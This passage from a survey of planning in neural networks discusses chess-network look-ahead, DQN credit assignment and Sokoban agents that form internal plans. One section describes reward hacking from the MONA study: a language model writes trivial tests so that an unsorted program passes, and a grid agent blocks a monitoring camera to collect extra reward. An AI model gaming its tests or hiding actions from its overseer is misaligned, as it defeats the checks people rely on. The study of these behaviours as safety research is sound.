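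Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the current decision. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often connects the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. The researchers set that connection to zero, changing one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third half-move was a rook move, blocking the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square had an effect of at least that size in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

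Finally, a probe (a small classifier) trained to predict the third half-move from Leela's internal activity was right 92 per cent of the time. The board determines that move, so a probe could in principle compute it without Leela's help, but the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that the network represents particular future moves and uses them to choose its next move. They apply to difficult positions that the researchers selected for the purpose. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest of the selected puzzles. The landing square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, possibly because the reply was so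 obvious. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

### How far ahead, and how reliably

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead a network looks and whether it compares lines of play. The signals of look-ahead reach the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. They weaken with distance, and by the seventh half-move the probe does only somewhat better than on a random network. They also depend heavily on the type of sequence. The fifth half-move's landing square mattered a lot when the opponent had captured on the square of each earlier move, but barely at all when the fifth half-move was a capture on the square where the opponent had just moved.

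To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if later moves count for or against each option. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes its top two candidate moves mostly with separate internal features, sharing on average 7 per cent of the most influential ones. This looks more like scoring options side by side than working through a tree of moves.

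Miłosz and colleagues measured how well the same newer network finds forced mates without search. "Mate in five" means five moves by the winning side, or nine half-moves, and the network had to play all its moves correctly.

| Mate in | Whole line correct | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

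The last column roughly estimates how often the network finds the first move of each mate. Finding the first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four, so the estimate for mates in five is 58.0 divided by 77.2. This assumes that the remaining problems are about as hard as those in the test. The first move seems to become harder to find as the mates get longer, so the drop isn't only due to longer lines giving more chances to go wrong. A search with enough time would find all these mates.

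Even when the network represents the winning line, it may play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 68.3 per cent of these failures, Leela chose a quiet move. Adjusting the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

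They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. That is plausible, but the same push also led the network to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may work partly by favouring sacrifices, which puzzles reward. Leela's own value estimates are more telling, because in 97 per cent of the failures they were higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose. A one-move search using the same network would have corrected most of these failures.

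Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate at once, but the network gives the mating move only 28.8 per cent and prefers a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that has nothing to do with the mate raises this to 91.7 per cent. That pawn wouldn't affect a program that tried the move on an internal board and checked for mate.

### Stored patterns or look-ahead

*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, by the forum user p.b. (2024), disputes the look-ahead interpretation. It suggests that Leela may instead have learned "multi-move patterns", which include conditions on where pieces can go later. For example, the knight sacrifice on g6 works only if a rook can reach h4. A network that had stored this pattern would have to keep track of h4, so tampering with its representation of that square would hurt its play, even if it never worked through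 the sequence of moves in advance. Most of Jenner's results fit this account too.

To test it, p.b. gave Leela 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half, and did better on long mates than on short ones, the opposite of what you would expect from a player that calculates. It put White's winning chances at only around 40 per cent on average when it found the move, and 30 per cent when it didn't. One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied that these problems were probably too hard, so Leela often chose a natural-looking first move without seeing why it won. Jenner's selection was meant to remove such cases. The reply explains the low winning estimates, but it means that a correct first move proves little by itself. The same author thinks it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and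 expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

Puzzle results may be even weaker evidence of how well a network plays ordinary games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

A network that relies on stored patterns should struggle more with unfamiliar kinds of chess than one that looks ahead. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves and tested it on variants. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, it still made legal moves 99 per cent of the time, but fell from third to fifth in a tournament against five weak settings of Stockfish. It came last in Horde, where White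 has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, with 107 wins in 500 games. This suggests that its knowledge of the rules generalised better than its strategy. But Horde also changes the goal, so a network that looked ahead but judged the outcome by the values of ordinary chess would fail as well. The transformer was also a much weaker player than the other networks discussed here, about average for Lichess.

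A cleaner experiment would be to train a network on many examples of one kind of sacrifice and one kind of mate, but remove every position in which that sacrifice leads to that mate. A network that can work through future moves internally should often solve the removed positions anyway, while one that relies on complete stored patterns should mostly fail.

Interventions could also help if they did more than disrupt the correct answer. Researchers could replace the network's internal representation of the opponent's reply with that of a different legal reply. If the network is following a line of play, its predicted third half-move should change to the correct answer to the new reply, and it should abandon its first move if the new reply refutes it. It's unclear where in the network to make this change, because Cruz found no direct effect from disturbing the representation of the opponent's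 moves, although probes could partly decode them.

The evidence so far supports a modest form of look-ahead, in which the network uses information about particular future moves, but it doesn't establish that the network simulates positions one after another. Stored patterns explain well why the effects depend so much on the type of sequence and why the opponent's replies matter so little. They explain less well why the same attention head carries information back from the third, fifth and seventh half-moves. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching, but a mixture of the two seems most likely.

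### What follows when the code has no search

A chess network without a search procedure could still plan at decision time, and Leela's network is a serious candidate for having learned to do so in some form. Because the DeepMind transformer is comparable in design and strength, Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something similar, but they experimented only on Leela's network.

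The code limits any planning inside such a network because it fixes the number of layers. The DeepMind transformer would also have to start planning again at every move.

Minimal planning is easier to establish. Both networks have learned to give up pieces for a later win, which requires sensitivity to what will be useful later. DeepMind's network acquired this sensitivity entirely through supervised learning, which Butlin argues does not instil it. Butlin's argument seems to fail here because the labels already contained the long-term value of each move, which Stockfish had calculated by searching. Inferring planning ability from the training method therefore also requires knowing where the training examples came from.

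What counts as the system also matters. Leela's policy network has no search in it, but the Leela chess engine runs a search that uses the network. In the DeepMind tournament, searching with 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating by 566 points. Someone who inspected only the network would have missed the search, which is the part of the engine that most clearly plans.

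## Atari agents: what training on delayed reward teaches

DeepMind's chess network learned from scores that Stockfish had already worked out by searching. An agent learning to play an Atari video game receives only the screen image and the change in game score after each button press. If a move raises the score only much later, the agent has to learn the connection through its own play. DeepMind's DQN (short for "deep Q-network") learned this way and reached human-level scores on Atari games in 2015. If training alone can show that a system plans, DQN should be one of the easier cases.

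### Why Butlin separates DQN from AlexNet

Dung's claim that reinforcement learning teaches sensitivity to instrumental value comes from Butlin, who compares DQN with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet receives a picture and gives each of 1,000 categories a probability. During training, it also receives the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make that label more probable next time. Labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet could never gain by giving a worse answer now to get a better opportunity later. Its training also takes no account of any effect an answer might have on later pictures.

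Unlike AlexNet, DQN isn't given the correct output during training, and the button it presses helps determine what it sees next. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a part of the game where points are available, so DQN has to learn which situations are worth getting into. On Butlin's account, DQN is therefore an agent but AlexNet is not, because an agent has to learn from information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and work towards a good result over a whole episode.

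Several quite different algorithms meet this condition. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of which state follows each action and another of the reward in each state, and chooses actions by calculating the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps. Monte Carlo control plays many episodes, averages the total reward that came after each action in each state, and favours the actions with the highest averages, without recording which states follow. Of the two, only R-Max does decision-time planning, so knowing that a system was trained by reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell whether it plans in this way.

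Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a trained reinforcement learner does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because instrumental value explains its outputs only through the origin of its training data. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's scores is close to this case. Butlin's criterion therefore depends partly on a system's history, and it can count only one of two identically behaving systems as an agent. This conflicts somewhat with the view of Dung, who borrows the criterion but treats planning as an ability and wants an account of agency to be fairly neutral about where agents come from. For predicting what a system will do, the ability matters more than the history, and the copy has as much of that ability as the original.

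### Passing credit backwards

For each button in each situation, DQN estimates how much reward will follow from pressing it. These estimates are its Q-values, and it normally presses the button with the highest one. To improve them it uses temporal-difference learning, which compares an estimate with what the agent finds one step later:

error = *R* + γ × *Q*(new state, best action) − *Q*(old state, action taken)

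*R* is the reward the agent has just received and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms together are a slightly better estimate than the old one because they include one real reward. The agent multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate.

A two-state game illustrates this. In the first state, the agent can grab, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, or wait, which gives no reward and leads to the second state. There it can collect a reward of 10, which also ends the game. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. In each pass, the agent plays the game twice, once grabbing and once waiting to collect the 10.

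In the first pass, grabbing has an error of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. Waiting has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, because the estimates in the second state are still 0. The agent then collects the 10, and the estimate for collecting rises to 5. In the second pass, the best action in the second state has an estimate of 5, so the error for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The estimate for waiting rises to 2.25, while the estimate for grabbing rises to only 0.75.

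| After pass | Grab | Wait | Collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 1 | 9 | 10 |

With a discount of 0, the error for waiting is 0 + 0 × 5 − 0 = 0 from the second pass onward. The agent still learns that collecting is worth 10, but its estimate for waiting stays at 0, so it takes the 1. In this game, the discount alone determines whether the agent learns instrumental value.

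A discount between 0 and 1 limits how long training can teach an agent to wait for a reward. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 1.09 when it is 21 steps away and 0.98 when it is 22 steps away. An immediate reward of 1 is then worth more, so even an agent with perfect estimates would take it. Making the distant reward ten times larger only about doubles that distance, since the discounted value of 100 drops below 1 at 44 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the reward of 10 remains the better choice up to 229 steps away.

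### Training that fails to teach it

Dung says only that reinforcement learning "typically" ensures this sensitivity, and it can fail to do so in at least two ways. One is training on single-step episodes. The usual example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different odds, where the learner has to find out which machine pays best. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment.

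But training on a bandit can teach instrumental value if it counts the rewards from several pulls together. In one experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network with a memory had five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm gave 5. This informative arm earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a guess among the others, so it would be a poor choice if training counted each pull separately. But pulling it first and then the best arm four times earns an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained network did this.

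Training may also fail because the agent never comes across the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player scores nothing until the character has climbed down ladders, avoided a rolling skull and reached a key. DQN scored zero, even though its training objective was the same as in its successful games and so counted rewards that far ahead. While all rewards and estimates are zero, every temporal-difference error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so there is no credit to pass back to earlier actions.

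Long sequences make this much worse. Suppose a reward lies behind 20 choices, each with two options, and a wrong choice ends the game. An agent choosing at random reaches the reward about once in a million games. The tiny game has a mild version of the problem. After the first pass, grabbing has an estimate of 0.5 and waiting has 0, so an agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would never wait again. This is why reinforcement learners usually take some actions at random during training. Researchers later got much further in Montezuma's Revenge by giving agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding the reward.

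DeepMind trained DQN separately on each game, so the version that played Montezuma's Revenge counts as a separate system. It was trained on delayed reward but learned no sensitivity to the game's distant rewards. Anyone who infers minimal planning from training should therefore also check that the agent collected delayed rewards, and that it couldn't have done so by taking the best immediate reward at each step.

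### Shortening the reach of reward

If delayed reward teaches an agent to prepare for later steps, then stopping later reward from reinforcing earlier actions should keep it from learning this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this experiment in *MONA* (2025), although their aim was to make AI safer by preventing multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent uses several steps to earn high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

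MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on the reward for that action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. The reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them for correctness. It then wrote the program, which earned up to 1 point for the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. Easy tests had instrumental value because they made the second reward easier to earn.

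Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit this. After 300 to 400 training steps, its tests were narrower than those of the model trained with MONA, and after about 500 it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For one list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. Returning the list took eight fewer characters than sorting it, which was worth 0.016 points.

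The model trained with MONA had the same grader and rewards, but the reward for the program no longer affected how it learned to write tests. This model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less reward in training, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

This is fairly direct evidence that how far ahead reward reaches in training determines whether a model learns to set things up for later. It doesn't explain why the MONA model didn't also write trivial tests, which would still have been correct. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said the grader was instructed to check correctness but probably also favoured more thorough tests. With a grader that rewarded only correctness, he would expect the model to keep its initial habit of writing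 reasonable tests, since training would not favour either kind. The team didn't run that version. So MONA removes the incentive to set up a later reward, but what the model does instead depends on the grader and on the model's earlier habits.

A second experiment varied how far ahead reward counted, in smaller increments. In a game called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera to block its view and then push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the reward for a second box always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

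Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps back value could travel, from 1 to 50. With a limit of 1 step, and approval calculated from a player that behaves as intended, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the limit rose. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent learned to do it only at higher limits.

They also trained neural networks on the game. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from their released data, and then trained networks whose approval came from a learned classifier. The last row below shows the best result from these networks.

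| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, short training | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking isn't enough by itself. In the short run, the network rarely managed the task at all, apparently because Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The full MONA run doesn't have this problem. Its success also doesn't depend only on the agent never discovering the trick, because when Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always blocked the camera, training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

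An agent trained with a discount of 0 can still learn to take steps that only help later. The MONA agent pushes a box across the grid over several steps because the approval tells it which steps are useful. In the tiny game, if an overseer gave 9 points of approval for waiting, an agent with a discount of 0 would learn to wait, even though no credit passes back from the 10. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training on single steps produces the best possible long-run behaviour if the approval is perfect. But if the overseer calculated approval from how each episode turned out, MONA would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning.

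The number of steps over which training propagates reward back therefore doesn't reliably show how far ahead an agent plans, unless we also know what the reward contains. With MONA, the foresight comes from the overseer, so it is limited to what the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol this way, because human experts at first thought the move was a blunder.

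Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent trained to look one step ahead earns 91, while one trained to look two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does better only because the option with the best immediate reward also happens to be best in the long run.

### Testing whether an agent uses outcomes

None of this requires DQN to predict anything when it acts, because its choices are model-free. Butlin accepts that neither DQN nor AlexNet reasons much about its outputs, and so bases the difference between them on how they learned.

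Dung calls this kind of choice habitual control. In goal-directed control, which is a form of decision-time planning, a system separately represents how good an outcome is and which actions lead to it, then combines the two when it chooses. One way to distinguish habitual from goal-directed control by behaviour is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used on their lever-pressing rats. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless while the agent cannot take the action that leads to it, then checks whether the agent still takes that action once it can.

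The same test can be run on the tiny game. Suppose the trained agent estimates 1 for grabbing, 9 for waiting and 10 for collecting. The experimenter changes the reward for collecting to 0 and starts the agent directly in the second state until it has learned this. Back in the first state, its estimate for waiting is still 9, because it hasn't waited since the change. So it waits and gets nothing. Each time this happens, the estimate halves, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56, so the agent goes through four such games before it prefers to grab the 1. An agent that looked up where waiting leads and the current reward there would grab immediately.

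DQN should fail this test in much the same way, since it learns by the same rule. Its neural network makes the result a bit less clear-cut, because adjusting the estimates for one screen also changes those for similar screens. A small change in behaviour after devaluation therefore wouldn't show that DQN predicts outcomes.

Failing the test is also weak evidence that an agent cannot plan. The rats that had pressed the lever 500 times failed it, but presumably they could connect the lever with the pellets before longer practice turned pressing into a habit.

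### A model-free network that passes the two-step task

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for the same difference over a long series of choices. In a typical version, the player first chooses A or B. A leads to state X 80 per cent of the time and to Y otherwise, while B usually leads to Y. X and Y each give a reward with a probability that changes over time.

Suppose the player chooses A, lands in Y by the rare route and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, since A has just led to a win. A model-based learner switches to B, because B is the better way to get back to Y. The two kinds of learner differ only after a rare transition:

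| Last round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | repeat | repeat |
| Rare route, win | repeat | switch |
| Common route, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare route, no win | switch | repeat |

To study how the brain's prefrontal cortex learns, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave this task to a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action and the reward for it. They trained it with a model-free algorithm over many episodes, then froze its weights, which stopped further training. In the test the network still adapted to which state was giving rewards, and its choices followed the model-based pattern. All eight training runs gave this result.

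Because the weights were frozen, this adaptation had to come from the network's changing internal activity. The slow, model-free training had produced a second, faster learning procedure inside the network. Model-free training therefore doesn't determine how the trained network chooses actions. This weakens the inference from training in a way that Dung doesn't discuss. Training on delayed reward guarantees at most minimal planning, but it might also produce decision-time planning.

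*Learning to reinforcement learn*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same pattern but warns that a model-free system can also produce it if it represents the situation in a suitable way. The researchers suspected that their own network worked like this. For example, a player could follow a fixed rule of choosing A after a win at X or a loss at Y, and B otherwise. This rule reproduces every entry in the model-based column without the player having to predict where an action will lead. In the 2016 version, the odds of getting from A to X stayed the same throughout, so training could have built them into such a rule.

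The 2018 paper has somewhat better evidence. Wang and colleagues also looked at how the outcomes of several earlier rounds influenced each choice. The network's pattern resembled one seen in rats, which they report rules out one of the model-free explanations of the rats' choices. They also compared one trained network's reward-prediction errors (the differences between expected and actual reward) with those of a model-based learner and a model-free learner. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's errors, and the model-free learner's for practically none.

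This counts against a rule that uses only the last round, but it doesn't exclude a network that keeps a running estimate of which state is currently giving rewards and has learned to choose A when that state is probably X. Such a network would have inferred something hidden about its situation, which is more than ordinary habit, but it wouldn't compare the consequences of A and B before choosing. *Learning to reinforcement learn* predicts that networks trained this way will fall into a "grey area" between model-free and model-based.

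A harder version of the task, used in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024), might help. The route from the first choice to the second state sometimes reverses, and the player receives a signal when it does. The fixed rule would then lead the player to the wrong state. But a network trained on enough reversals could learn a second rule to use after the signal, so the best test would be a route change that never occurred in training.

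### Does searching ahead amount to acting for reasons?

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners which use a model to search forward, predicting outcomes before they act, are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Butlin thinks such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

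In the tiny game, the temporal-difference learner stores only the number 9 for waiting. It has no record that waiting leads to the second state or that the reward of 10 is there. A model-based agent represents both facts, and its choice changes if either of them does.

Dung replies that this is just goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually require more. The human brain also calculates the likely outcomes of movements in ways people can't notice or reflect on, and it would be odd to say that someone acts for those reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. The beliefs must be fairly independent of what the system wants, combine with one another, and change with new evidence. Dung thinks that some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs, and leaves open whether less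 demanding conditions could also be enough for acting for reasons.

This disagreement is largely about how much "for reasons" should require. Butlin doesn't claim that an agent searching through a game tree reflects on its motives, and Dung doesn't deny that it uses predicted outcomes to choose. They agree that some systems represent what their actions lead to and use that representation when choosing, while others don't, and this difference is more useful for judging whether a system plans. R-Max clearly does this, because it keeps the representation in a table that anyone can read. The recurrent network's behaviour in the two-step task doesn't show whether it does. Settling that would require looking for such a representation inside the network and changing it to see whether the choices change too. Researchers have since done this with an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban through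 model-free training.

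## A Sokoban agent that learned to form plans inside its network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. Walking into a box moves it one square if the square on the other side is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and if that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses levels with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Solving a level in 30 steps, a typical length, therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

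Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns 0.9 at once but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never earn the reward of 10. The right move is to push the box out of the way, which loses 0.1 and leads to a reward only many steps later. An agent that reliably solves such levels has at least minimal planning. It is harder to tell whether, before moving, it works out where the boxes will go.

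### An agent with no world model and no search procedure

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a DeepMind agent called DRC, short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". The main version has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. A summary of the whole board also feeds into each update. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". It keeps its numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation across moves.

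DeepMind trained the agent with a model-free method. The agent has no built-in component for predicting the next board and no built-in procedure for trying out sequences of moves. Even so, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set after a billion steps of training. I2A, an agent that simulates future moves with a learned model, solved 84 per cent when Guez and colleagues trained it in the same framework. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

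The best hint that DRC planned came from giving it more time. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept computing. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. The extra steps didn't help a simpler recurrent network that didn't store its numbers by board square. Guez and colleagues, who defined planning by behaviour, concluded that their agent had many of the characteristics of a planner. But the extra steps might just have let information spread across the board before learned rules of thumb chose the moves.

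### Reading, tracing and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and examined its network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is a definition of decision-time planning that doesn't require a separate world model.

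The researchers guessed that a plan might consist of two values for each square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each value can be up, down, left, right or "never". They trained probes to read these values from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square. If the probes work, their outputs can be drawn as arrows on the board to show the routes the network has planned for the boxes and the agent.

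The probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's path and above 0.86 for the boxes in every layer, according to an online summary of the study, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*. A perfect score is 1, and the scoring gives the rare directions as much weight as the common "never". Control probes that read the board instead of the network scored 0.2 and 0.25. These are easy to beat because each reads only one square or a small patch, and the right direction depends on what lies elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that the network has gathered information from across the board, but not that it uses this information to choose moves.

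The second step was to trace how the arrows changed from tick to tick. Routes tended to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. Some routes also changed. In one level, the network first routed a box down a corridor, where the box would have kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced this one. In another level, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one.

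Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen. They also changed the walls during play, which never happens in training. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a route, the network found another route. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network switched to it in three of five examples. Memorising complete routes in training would not explain these changes.

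A test with corridors of different lengths gives more systematic evidence. In these levels, as in the example above, the tempting first push blocks the way to another box. Bush and colleagues measured how many extra steps of computation the agent needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none when the corridor was 2 squares long, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14, so each extra step let it handle about four more squares. The probes showed a route growing back from the far end, so the extra steps did not seem to be only the time that simple information about a distant box takes to spread. In the longest corridors, the plan began with the tempting push and changed once this route reached the entrance.

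The third step was to change the plan and see whether the agent followed the new one. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe uses a learned list of 32 weights to read "down" from a square's numbers. Adding these weights to the numbers makes the network represent "down" more strongly at that square. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction on the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights.

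| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets of weights. But changes that used the probes' weights worked more often in every layer, and much more often in the third. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route, although the researchers had marked only its first square. The change apparently altered the plan as well as the next move.

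The plan representations also emerged at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to plan.

### Harder levels, and walking in circles

Handmade levels with two clear routes are a fairly easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues probed their own DRC network on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for the boxes predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. If the agent uses this information, it plans at least 50 steps ahead in these levels.

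Interventions were less successful here. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49 per cent of cases on average, and changing the agent's own direction in only 7 per cent. The figure for boxes rises to 82.5 per cent if success means that the agent accepts at least one of the three alternative directions. The agent often ignored a change that would have left a box stuck against a wall, and when the researchers stopped intervening, it usually went back to a better plan. One would expect this behaviour from a system that checks its plans, but the researchers suspect that changing one square also leaves contradictory information on the others, which may disrupt the network.

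At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Circling gives the network time to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. In levels that the agent solved only when given six idle steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

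### The algorithm in the weights

Probes can show what a network represents, but not how it produces the representation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the 2024 network does this from its weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square, which form 32 maps of the board, called channels. Many channels show planned moves directly, so no probe is needed to read them. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry planned routes.

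The network builds a route roughly like this:

1. It marks first moves next to the boxes and the agent, and last moves next to the targets.
2. At each update, learned weights extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along a route that has run into an obstacle and erase its last squares, which allows another route to take over.
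4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Some channels store moves planned for much later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can keep the second box's move in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once and stops when the two searches meet. With three options at each of ten steps, two searches of five steps each try 2 × 3^5 = 486 sequences, compared with 59,049 for a single search from the start. The DRC network marks squares on a map rather than listing sequences. Growing a route from both ends saves it time, because the two ends meet in about half as many updates as a route grown from one end would need.

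To test this account, the researchers stopped the route channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the route channels. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that the agent ignored a wall once they had removed the negative values. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained independently.

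In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. They had found neither several plans at the same time nor a value for each plan. The later study found competing routes side by side, and a rough equivalent of value in how strongly each is active. But this value doesn't include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The network usually takes a shorter route only because it connects sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

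The weights contain only part of a world model. They encode where a push takes a box and which pushes are impossible, but they don't produce the complete next board. This is still enough for decision-time planning. The network predicts where pushes would take the boxes, drops routes that don't work and moves according to the routes that remain. Unlike AlphaGo, which compares whole simulated futures, it compares pieces of a route.

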